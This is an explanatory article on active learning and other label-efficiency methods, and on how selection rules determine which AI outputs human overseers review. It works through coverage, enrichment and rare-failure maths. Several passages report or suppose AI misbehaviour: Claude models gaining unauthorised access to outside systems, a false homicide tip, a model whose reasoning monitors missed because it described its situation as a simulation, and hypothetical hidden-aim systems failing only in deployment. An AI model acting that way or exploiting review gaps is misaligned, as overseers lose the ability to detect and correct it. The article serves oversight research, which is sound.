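# How label-efficiency methods change what human overseers see

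## How do algorithms decide which cases a person will judge?

Label-efficiency methods are ways to train or check an AI system with fewer human judgements than a full review would take. A label is a judgement about a case, such as "harmful" or "response A is better". The pool is the set of unlabelled cases, and the budget is the number of them that people can judge. The budget is usually much smaller than the pool, so there has to be a rule for selecting cases. Active learning is the practice of using an algorithm to select them so that fewer labels are needed. The unreviewed remainder is the set of cases that no person judges.

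Labels are scarce mainly because people take a long time to produce them. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the phonemes in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech, and that marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires a biologist with a PhD. Language models add to the problem because they write outputs much faster than experts can read them. Ye and Benton (2026) study this situation in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, assuming that experts could judge any given output well enough.

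The plainest use of a label is to train a model on it directly. Language-model developers also use labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person. In the standard recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

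The language model then trains against r, including on all the outputs that nobody looked at. This can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report further reductions. People also label outputs to check systems already in use. JP Morgan Chase runs an annotation system, *MAFA* (2025), on thousands of customer queries a day. It gives an uncertainty estimate with its annotations so that the bank's experts can concentrate on "ambiguous or critical cases".

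The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the case for applying these methods to oversight in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. His running example is a question-answering system. It could learn to imitate people from a database of human answers, which many models could reuse. Scoring the system's own answers trains it better, but those scores apply only to one algorithm at one stage of its training, so people have to score again when the algorithm changes and gives different answers. Christiano lists three ways to reduce the scoring people must do: train an evaluator to predict the human scores, use active learning, and use semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. He thought that training schemes with more human interaction tend to be easier to control, and that reducing the effort this interaction takes would make them more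 competitive. He also saw that collecting feedback was already holding up experiments.

Active learning, in Christiano's description, directs human attention to "the cases that are most likely to be informative" rather than to all cases or a random subset. A case is informative in this sense if its label would change the model. An overseer worried about a disaster might want quite different labels. Active learning is also in some tension with the oversight scheme that Christiano's essay was meant to support. In that scheme, as described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the learner tries to do what an evaluator would rate highly, and the evaluator actually rates some data points picked at random, so every data point has some chance of being rated. Active learning can leave much of the pool with no such chance, a drawback Christiano does not discuss.

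### What can happen to a case

A selection rule splits the pool into cases that people judge, cases that a machine labels, and cases that get no label. One of these groups may be empty. Active learning usually selects the hard cases and semi-supervised learning the easy ones, according to *Beyond Active Learning* (2023). *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combines the two. In each round, its algorithm ranks the unlabelled images, sends the ones it is least certain about to a person, labels the ones it is most certain about itself, and leaves the rest unused until a later round.

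When language models do the labelling, the dominant arrangement, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), is for the model to label everything and for a confidence score to decide which labels people review. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the cases below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. Passing a case from an automated reviewer to a stronger model or a person is called escalation. On a set of mathematics problems, the scheme cut labelling costs by 78.51% while keeping the error rate under 5%. That rate is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show which kinds of case have the most errors.

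The baseline for any selection rule is random sampling, which gives every case an equal chance of being chosen, regardless of what any model predicts. Random sampling can easily miss a rare class. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, imagine a class that contains 1 text in 1,000 and a budget of 500 labels. The chance that a random sample contains no member of the class is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

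### Scoring the pool

Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases on which the current model is least confident. Write p₁ for the probability the model gives its top label, p₂ for that of the runner-up, and p(y) for that of any label y. There are three standard scores:

- least confidence: 1 − p₁ (high means unsure)
- margin: p₁ − p₂ (low means unsure)
- entropy: −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over all labels (high means unsure)

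Suppose a model sorts chatbot replies into "harmless", "rude" and "dangerous", and take one confident prediction and one unsure one.

| Prediction (harmless, rude, dangerous) | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.01 |

Entropy with three labels cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10, so the second prediction is close to maximum uncertainty. All three scores rank this pair the same way, but they can differ on other pairs. For example, margin ranks (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) as less certain than (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), while the other two scores reverse the order. With only two labels, all three always give the same ranking and pick the cases with probabilities nearest 50%.

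A similar pattern holds for reward models. In the linear reward model that Liu and colleagues analyse, the information in a comparison is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted chance that A wins. This factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0099 at q = 0.99. Other things equal, a comparison with a 99% predicted chance that A wins therefore provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even one.

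In disagreement-based querying, several models, together called a committee, each label every case, and the cases they disagree on most go to a person. The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of models that did not choose the most common label. In a committee of four, a 2–2 split scores 0.5, a 3–1 split scores 0.25 and a unanimous vote scores zero. Settles notes that committees of two or three have worked well in practice.

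Pseudo-labelling assigns labels without a person. If p₁ reaches a threshold, the model's top label becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as true. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) set the threshold at 0.95 for most experiments. A case below the threshold contributes nothing to that training step, but it may qualify later if the model's confidence in it rises. The method reached 88.61% accuracy on a ten-class image benchmark with four human labels per class, which explains its appeal. Confident errors, cases where the model is wrong but reports high confidence, also go into the training data.

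The selection rules that involve people date from the early 1990s. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed asking about inputs that split a committee of models in half. It illustrated the idea with the game of high–low, in which a player guesses a hidden number and is told whether it is higher or lower. A guess in the middle of the remaining interval always yields one bit of information, while random guesses increasingly fall where the player already knows the answer. The analysis assumes that some model in the family gets every case right. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) later analysed the committee as a filter on a random stream of inputs. Lewis and Gale (1994) instead used a single classifier's own probability estimates and named the method uncertainty sampling. On newswire headlines, fewer than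 1,000 labels chosen this way were usually as effective as 100,000 or more random ones.

The gains from choosing which cases to label vary. In Settles's example of sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73%. Ye and Benton tested two ways to choose which outputs should get expert feedback for improving a reward model through its prompt. Choosing the outputs on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random. Their expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person, and they selected from only about 100 samples at a time, so the result may not hold generally.

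### Five replies and two reviews

An algorithm might have to choose which two of five chatbot replies a person will label "harmful" or "harmless". One model estimates the probability that each reply is harmful, and a separate committee of four models votes on its label.

| Reply | Estimated chance of harm | Committee votes for "harmful" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | 0.01 | 0 of 4 | harmless |
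| Rude joke about a politician | 0.48 | 2 of 4 | harmless |
| Cleaning tip: mix bleach with ammonia | 0.02 | 0 of 4 | harmful |
| How a locksmith opens a jammed door | 0.30 | 1 of 4 | harmless |
| Wrong medicine dose for a child, in a language scarce in the training data | 0.10 | 2 of 4 | harmful |

Uncertainty sampling sends the joke and the locksmith to a person because their scores, 0.48 and 0.30, are closest to 0.5. The committee splits evenly on the joke and the medicine dose, so a person sees those. Pseudo-labelling at a threshold of 0.95 sends nothing to a person. The machine labels the soup recipe and the cleaning tip "harmless" and leaves out the other three replies. If uncertainty sampling and pseudo-labelling are combined, as in Wang and colleagues' design, people judge the joke and the locksmith, the machine labels the soup and the cleaning tip, and the medicine dose is left for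 another round.

None of the rules in the example sends the cleaning tip to a person, although mixing those two chemicals gives off toxic gas. The model is confidently wrong about the tip, and the committee makes the same error. The numbers are invented to produce this result and are not evidence of how often it happens in practice. Random sampling would show a person the cleaning tip with probability 2/5, but it would miss both harmful replies with probability 3/10.

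### Inclusion probability and enrichment

That 2/5 is an inclusion probability, the chance that a given case is selected for human review. Under random sampling, it equals the budget divided by the pool size for every case. For a fixed model and pool, rules that take the top of a ranking give each case an inclusion probability of one or zero. The cleaning tip gets zero, so running the same rule again would not select it.

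Other rules select cases at random, with unequal probabilities. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels every case, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people correct a sample drawn using those estimates as the basis for each case's chance of selection. Zeng and colleagues use known probabilities to calibrate their thresholds. They look up the human label of a case with probability p and count any error they find 1/p times, so an error found at p = 0.1 counts as ten. If p = 0, the case is never checked, and weighting cannot account for its errors. A random audit, in which people review a random sample of the cases the selection rule did not choose, gives each of those cases a chance of review. Auditing one of the three replies that uncertainty sampling passed over would give the cleaning tip a one in three chance of being reviewed, but would require a third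 review.

Enrichment compares a rule with random sampling on one kind of case:

enrichment = (average inclusion probability of that kind of case) ÷ (budget ÷ pool size)

An enrichment of one means the rule performs the same as chance. For the two harmful replies, uncertainty sampling has an enrichment of zero. The committee selects one of the two, so its enrichment is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. This is better than random review, but the cleaning tip still has no chance of being selected, so an average over "harmful cases" can hide harmful cases that the rule never selects. High enrichment also doesn't guarantee high coverage. With a budget of 1% of the pool, an enrichment of five means that people see only 5% of the cases in question.

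### Rare, high-stakes, out-of-distribution

Rare, high-stakes and out-of-distribution cases are distinct, although the cases people fear most are often all three. A rare case is of a kind that makes up a small share of the pool. A high-stakes case can cause serious harm in a single instance, before anyone can correct it. An out-of-distribution case is unlike those in the model's training data. A headline about box-office takings is rare (about 1 in 1,000 in Lewis and Gale's collection) but harmless and written in ordinary newswire English. A question about the dose of a common medicine is high-stakes but routine for a health chatbot. Out-of-distribution cases may be common once a system is in use. For example, Christiano points out that users may respond to a system's mistakes with explicit, detailed corrections that people hardly ever make in conversation with each other.

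The three uncertainty scores and the vote count do not account for stakes, so a misfiled joke and a lethal instruction with the same predicted probabilities get the same score. An uncertainty estimate like the one at JP Morgan Chase can therefore identify ambiguous queries, but it would have to be supplemented to identify critical ones.

Uncertainty sampling has had its best-known success with rare classes, but that success depends on having suitable examples to start from. Lewis and Gale started each run with three known members of the class. When those three were badly unrepresentative, the algorithm took a long time to find more. Lewis and Gale warn that without a usable first classifier, the algorithm may in effect sample at random for a long time before it finds any member. For a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen, there are no examples to start from.

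Selection rules can favour unfamiliar cases or avoid them. Settles reports a worry that uncertainty sampling and committees waste labels on outliers. One remedy he describes is density weighting, which multiplies a case's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. This is sensible for a developer who wants accuracy on typical inputs. But in the basic form of density weighting, a message half as similar to the pool as another needs twice the uncertainty score to get the same priority for human review.

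## Why does it matter which cases go unreviewed?

Christiano makes the basic argument in *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, his essay on active learning for opaque predictors. He had proposed systems that act on predictions of what a person would say or approve, and he wanted to know how well they would cope with prediction errors. He saw two ways errors could cause serious trouble. The system might keep making bad predictions in situations that people rarely or never explore, so nobody corrects them, or it might make only a handful of bad predictions, with catastrophic consequences. Either could happen in a system with excellent average accuracy. Christiano thought the unexplored situations were the more fundamental problem.

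He turned this into a puzzle in which a system answers 100,000 questions a day and a person has time to answer exactly one of them. A day is good only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable, so one unacceptable prediction makes it a bad day. The aim is to choose which question the person answers each day to minimize the number of bad days.

Christiano measures errors in bits of log loss. A predictor loses one extra bit when it gives the right answer half the probability that a better predictor gives it. He assumes that the system will fall at most 10 bits behind an acceptable predictor over everything it trains on. On a bad day it falls at least one bit behind across all 100,000 questions, so a randomly chosen question accounts for at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. If humans review one random question a day, using up the 10 bits can therefore take 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days,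 or about 2,700 years. Christiano doubted that any strategy for choosing questions could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In the worst case he considered, many models are equally likely, each gives one peculiar answer, and a human answer may rule out only one of them.

### A wrong hypothesis that is nearly always right

Christiano describes a predictor that gives 50% probability to the intended model of its environment and 50% to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation controlled by an adversary. The two might disagree in only very few situations, which the adversary has chosen strategically. A single human answer in any of these situations would rule out the simulation hypothesis, but answers elsewhere wouldn't help distinguish the two because both predict them equally well.

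Christiano calls this kind of error exotic, but ordinary training could produce errors with the same structure. A content filter trained mostly on English might have learned to flag all threats or only threats in English. Both rules give the same label to every English message. A reviewer could confirm a million English labels without learning which rule the filter follows, but could find out by checking how it labels one threat in another language.

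If a predictor kept an explicit list of hypotheses, people could answer the question on which the hypotheses conflict most. Christiano notes that this would limit the bad days to 1,000 as long as at least a thousandth of the hypotheses were acceptable. But the predictors he worried about are opaque, so nobody can read such a list from them. The predictor could instead be used to find questions it will answer badly, but it may do badly either because it still has something to learn or because people's answers vary and no predictor could do better. A label helps only in the first case, and Christiano saw no clear way to tell the two apart. None of the standard criteria in active learning seemed to him to work in the worst case, a demanding standard that requires success even against adversarial errors. He left open whether any method could meet it.

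Some of the questions that matter may never appear in a log of outputs. Christiano imagines someone estimating how many 100-bit prime numbers there are by asking the system about those that start with 0 and those that start with 1, then splitting each group again. An absurdly high prediction for numbers starting with 100100 can distort the total even if nobody asks about that group, because the system's answers about larger groups depend on its predictions for the smaller groups within them. The splitting can produce more than 10^30 groups. A person who reviews only the final answers may notice that the total is wrong but won't see where the error came from.

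### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano later divided the problem of aligning AI systems with human intentions into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. To make this exact, let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what they have seen. Christiano's goal is that over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than

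ρk√T.

The loss per decision then falls as ρk/√T, so it halves when the system runs four times as long. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that could happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

In this setting, a good way to address the worry about unreviewed cases is for people to review a small random fraction of the outputs and for developers to retrain on what they find. If reviewers see each output with probability f, they also see each failure with probability f, so on average about 1/f failures happen before they see one, regardless of how rare the failure is. If people review one output in 1,000, about 1,000 failures happen first, however long that takes. That is probably acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes gets oven temperatures wrong.

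The reply holds only if failures repeat, people can undo them, and reviewers recognise them. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

The reply fails if even one instance is too many. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at Redwood Research, says that even if developers could judge every output perfectly during training, doing so all the time in deployment would probably cost too much. Without that check, the system would have to get things right every time, or very close to it. Ziegler describes a system with hidden aims that fails at random, so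 rarely that a failure probably won't occur in training but probably will in deployment, because the system is used so much more.

The same can happen without hidden aims. A failure that occurs once in 10 million outputs has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million training outputs, but a billion outputs in deployment would contain about 100 such failures. Reviewing outputs afterwards can't prevent the first failure. A person would have to see that output before it took effect, or researchers would have to search for such failures in advance.

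Many real failures fall between these extremes. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The public learned of the tip in October. Police can discard a false tip, but they may act on it before anyone notices that it is false.

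### How many reviews does a rare failure take?

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and people review 10,000 outputs at random. The chance that they see at least one instance is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one instance, they would have to review about 300,000 cases. An enrichment of E multiplies the chance that a given review turns up an instance by E, to E/100,000. The table assumes that the pool is much larger than the budget and that the reviews are independent draws.

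| Enrichment | Instances expected in 10,000 reviews | Chance of seeing at least one | Reviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | about 6,000 |
| 1 (random review) | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0% | about 3 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

With an enrichment of 50, a search that would probably fail will almost certainly succeed. But the table can be too optimistic if instances resemble each other. Suppose a pool of 10 million outputs contains 100 instances, and with a budget of 10,000 reviews each instance has a 5% chance of being reviewed, an enrichment of 50. If the 100 are near copies with nearly the same uncertainty score, a rule that selects the highest-scoring outputs will tend to select all of them or none. The chance of seeing at least one is then about 5%, far below the table's 99.3%.

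People currently review only a tiny fraction of AI outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles what AI companies have disclosed about the review of their internal AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. That is about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. By the paper's estimate, based on OpenAI's reporting, between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent runs went on to further review.

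At 50 random reviews a week, the 300,000 reviews in the table would take about 115 years. If the monitors always flagged the behaviour and people picked at random among the flags, its enrichment would be between 500 and 1,000, and reaching 95% confidence of seeing it would take six to twelve weeks. If the monitors never flagged it, its enrichment would be zero and people would never see it. The published review rate could be the same in both cases, so readers can infer very little from it alone about what the reviewers could find.

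### Random review as the standard of comparison

Random review of 10,000 outputs misses the behaviour in the example more than 90% of the time. If a selection rule with the same budget also misses it, the most likely explanation is that 10,000 reviews are too few. The rule is the problem only if it is worse than random review at finding that kind of case, meaning its enrichment for those cases is below one.

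Because the budget is fixed, enrichment averaged over the whole pool always equals one. Any rule that doesn't give all cases the same chance of review therefore has an enrichment below one for some of them. For example, a rule that spends half its budget on 1% of the cases has an enrichment of 50 for those cases and only about 0.5 for the rest. This is sensible if the rest are harmless, but not if they include the rare, high-stakes or unfamiliar behaviour that an overseer most needs to see.

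An enrichment of zero is much worse than a low one when review continues. After 30 rounds of 10,000 random reviews each, reviewers have a 95% chance of having seen the one-in-100,000 behaviour. If they use a rule that never selects it, their chance stays at zero unless retraining changes the model's scores, and the labels used for retraining come from the cases the rule selected.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows that reviewing a selected set of cases can uncover serious incidents but still miss others. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, comprising six runs. The scan left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access,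 and that set included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic came across the set in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

If each run counts as one transcript, the seven runs make up about one in 69 million transcripts, so random review would have had almost no chance of finding them. The first scan covered 0.03% of the wider set and included six of the seven, about 2,900 times as many as expected in a random sample of the same size. AI agents did the searching, so this isn't a measure of human review, but it shows what selection can achieve when people know where a failure is likely to be. That scan could not have found the fourth incident, because the people who defined the scan's scope did not know that the incident's transcripts belonged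 in it.

Zero coverage can also come from a software setting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content in these chats and the logging, so flagged messages reached no review process. Anthropic later ran another of its models over every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. Even a random review of 10,000 of the chats would have given each one some chance of being read, about 1 in 13,000.

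### When is a claim of human supervision justified?

Companies often say that a human is "in the loop" without saying which cases that human sees. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) sets out what would justify such a claim. It divides supervision into control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which works through policy and governance or by examining what has already happened. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs some form of control, because an alert about strange behaviour is useful only if someone can stop the system.

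Manheim and Homewood argue that a developer has to make a case that supervision is sufficient for a specific risk. The case should name the risk and the supervision method, explain how the method deals with its own likely failures, and be public or open to outside review. They suggest documenting when each method is used, how humans are involved, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail, and how it will be reviewed. A company that relies on uncertainty sampling would then have to list confident errors as a failure mode and say what it does about them.

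Where nothing better exists, they propose a simple measure of supervision:

coverage × detection × remediation.

If people review 5% of the harmful cases, recognise 80% of those and correct half of the ones they recognise, supervision corrects 2% of the harm. Better training could help reviewers recognise every harmful case they review, but supervision would still correct only 2.5% of the harm. As with enrichment, the calculation is more informative when done separately for each risk. Manheim and Homewood's argument is conceptual, and they don't test the measure.

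*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, also points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers and partly on how competent the reviewers are. Systems with similar average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

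Reviewing more cases helps little if reviewers can't detect the failures in them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice exercise independent judgement. Manheim and Homewood add that a second review can catch what a careless reviewer missed, but it won't help if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure. Random sampling also depends on reviewers' ability to detect failures, so a fair comparison between selection rules has to assume equally capable reviewers.

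*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track whether a person reviewed each AI-generated research output, how severe any defects were and when they were found, including for randomly selected subsets of outputs. If a defect was found only after an output was in use, the company could then tell from its records whether reviewers had missed it or had never seen the output.

Manheim and Homewood accept that some systems need little supervision and that others may be impossible to supervise meaningfully. The main limit they identify on review after the fact is whether people can reverse a failure once they have detected it. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment if they catch it in time, so late review is worthwhile. Other harms cannot be reversed, and reviewing them can at most help prevent the next one.

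### Review as one safeguard among several

A developer might object that this expects too much of human reviewers. Manheim and Homewood expect most systems to combine overlapping methods, and a missed case does harm only if the other safeguards also fail. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such safeguard, a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier may therefore stop even the first such attempt, which review after the fact cannot do.

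An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defends a broader plan of this kind, called "bumpers". The plan rests on the hypothesis that if an early, highly capable system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably detect the misalignment in time. The four incidents give the objection some support. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the cybersecurity classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

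The objection is strongest when safeguards fail independently, and in these cases they often didn't. In the four incidents, the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In the contractor chats, a single setting disabled both the blocking and the record that reviewers would have needed. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitors accepted that description.

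Other safeguards also depend on someone finding out what they let through. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release model checks only after it found the incidents.

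## When is it provably safe for a person not to look?

A person can safely skip a case if the labels people have already given leave only one possible answer for it. Active-learning theory defines this condition precisely. It also explains how a selection rule that seems sensible can permanently miss part of the pool, which Dasgupta illustrates in *Two faces of active learning* with four groups of cases on a line.

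### Four groups on a line

Suppose every case has a score and a classifier is a threshold on that score. The classifier labels cases at or above the threshold "harmful" and cases below it "harmless". (Dasgupta's own labels are plus and minus.) The table lists the groups from lowest to highest score and compares the threshold w, in the middle of group C, with the threshold w*, between groups A and B.

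| Group | Share of cases | True label | Threshold w | Threshold w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | harmless | right | right |
| B | 5% | harmful | all wrong | right |
| C | 5% | lower half harmless, upper half harmful | right | lower half wrong |
| D | 45% | harmful | right | right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

No threshold classifies every case correctly, because the harmful cases in B score lower than the harmless ones in C. The best available threshold is w*.

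A common form of uncertainty sampling starts with a few random labels, fits a threshold to them, and then repeatedly requests a label for the case closest to the threshold. If the random labels all come from A and D, the first threshold falls in C, near the middle of the line. The closest case is then also in C, and so is every later one. The threshold settles at w, and the error stays at 5% however many labels people provide. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) uses the same example to show that many active-learning rules are inconsistent, meaning they can fail to reach a good classifier even with unlimited labels.

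Random review would use about 5% of its labels on B and would eventually lead to w*. Under uncertainty sampling, B has an enrichment of zero after the starting sample. A larger random start helps in this example, reducing the chance that all the starting labels come from A and D from 35% with ten labels to 0.5% with 50. But even 1,000 random labels have about a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.01% of cases. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where an overlooked group could be in more places.

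The rule fails because it relies on a single fitted threshold. At the start, every threshold between A and D fits the labels equally well, and many of them would put B on the harmful side.

### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

An algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, known as CAL, keeps all of these possibilities open. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every case a label, and the class is the set of rules the learner considers, such as all thresholds. CAL works through a stream of cases:

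1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. When a case arrives, check whether all the remaining hypotheses give it the same label.
3. If they do, assign that label without asking anyone.
4. If any two differ, ask a person, and discard every hypothesis that conflicts with the answer.

The hypotheses that remain form the consistent set V, which theorists call the version space. The disagreement region contains the cases on which they differ:

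DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}.

People see a case only if the hypotheses consistent with the labels so far disagree about it. Skipping the other cases is safe if some hypothesis in the class, h*, is right about every case. Correct human labels never eliminate h*, so when all the remaining hypotheses agree on a case, h* is among them and their shared label is correct. This argument doesn't rely on averages, so it covers rare and dangerous cases as well as common ones.

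When a score threshold separates harmless cases from harmful ones, a person can leave most cases unlabeled. If the person labels a case with score 30 harmless and one with score 70 harmful, only the cases between them remain uncertain. A binary search, in which the person always labels a case in the middle of the uncertain range, needs about 20 labels where ordinary supervised learning might need a million.

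But the inference depends on the assumption, which is false for the four groups. If a case from B reaches CAL before any harmless case from C, its label rules out all higher thresholds, and CAL ends up at w*. If a harmless case from C arrives first, CAL rules out all lower thresholds, infers that everything in B is harmless, and never requests a label from B. This happens one time in three, since B is twice as large as the harmless half of C. The labels CAL requests afterwards would not reveal the mistake.

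### How many labels does the guarantee cost?

The cost depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a share r of cases. The disagreement coefficient is

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r,

where P is the share of cases in the region (strictly, θ is a supremum). For thresholds, a hypothesis within r of h* can lie on either side of it, so the region has size 2r and θ = 2. The coefficient remains a standard measure of label cost for algorithms like CAL, for example in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026).

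If ε is the error rate that a developer will accept, CAL needs at most on the order of

θ d log(1/ε)

labels, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is: the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible combination. Learning from random labels takes on the order of d/ε.

*Binary Classification*, lecture notes by Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), proves a version of this result for a finite class of |H| hypotheses. Let R be the highest error rate of any hypothesis in the consistent set. Every hypothesis in the set is within R of h*, so by the definition of θ, the disagreement region contains at most a share θR of cases. Outside that region, they make no errors. After 2θ ln(|H|/δ) more labels from inside the region, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that still fits has an error rate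 there of at most 1/(2θ). Its overall error rate is then at most θR × 1/(2θ) = R/2, so each batch of labels at least halves the worst remaining error.

For a class of a million thresholds and a total failure chance of 1%, CAL brings the error below 1% after seven halvings, using about 570 labels. The corresponding bound for labelling randomly chosen examples is about 1,800. For a target error of 0.01%, CAL needs about 1,200 labels and random selection about 184,000. If θ is small, people can therefore demand very low error rates without having to label many more examples.

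θ can also be so large that CAL saves nothing. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) notes that θ can be as high as 1/ε, so proving a saving usually means proving that θ is much smaller. Jamieson and colleagues say that calculating it is often impossible outside very tidy settings. Theorists are still working through fairly simple classes: *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound for decision trees.

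Rare harms are a bad case for CAL. Suppose harmful cases occupy a narrow interval of scores containing 0.01% of all cases, and the learner considers every possible interval. A hypothesis that calls almost everything harmless is then wrong only about 0.01% of the time, and a tiny harmful interval could lie almost anywhere. Dasgupta shows that θ is at least one divided by the interval's share of cases, so at least 10,000 here. Until a harmful case turns up, the remaining hypotheses disagree about almost every new case, so CAL sends almost all of them to a person. Finding the first harmful case takes 10,000 labels on average, the same as with random review.

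Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni observed the same pattern when they ran a related algorithm on intervals (*A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, 2007). The algorithm first requested every label, for a period roughly inversely proportional to the interval's share of cases, and then became much more efficient. In Dasgupta's analysis, the later phase behaves as if θ were 4. Lewis and Gale's searches for rare classes also depended on suitable starting examples. Without such an example, a learner that keeps every possibility open has no basis for skipping any case.

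### When no hypothesis is always right

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's algorithm, DHM, does not assume that some hypothesis is always right. h* now stands for the best hypothesis in the class, and the goal is an error rate close to that of h*, written ν.

DHM keeps one list of cases labeled by people and another of cases whose labels it has inferred. When a new case arrives, DHM fits one hypothesis that labels it harmful and another that labels it harmless. Both must match all the inferred labels and make as few errors as possible on the human ones. If one hypothesis has a much lower error rate over both lists, DHM gives the case that hypothesis's label. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, a person labels the case.

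With high probability, every inferred label matches the prediction of h*, the best hypothesis. If h* predicted the opposite label, some other hypothesis would have done better than h* by more than chance allows, which contradicts the definition of h*. An inferred label can still be wrong, because h* can be wrong, but these errors don't affect the search for h*. All the hypotheses still under consideration agree on the inferred labels, so an error in one changes all their error rates by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact.

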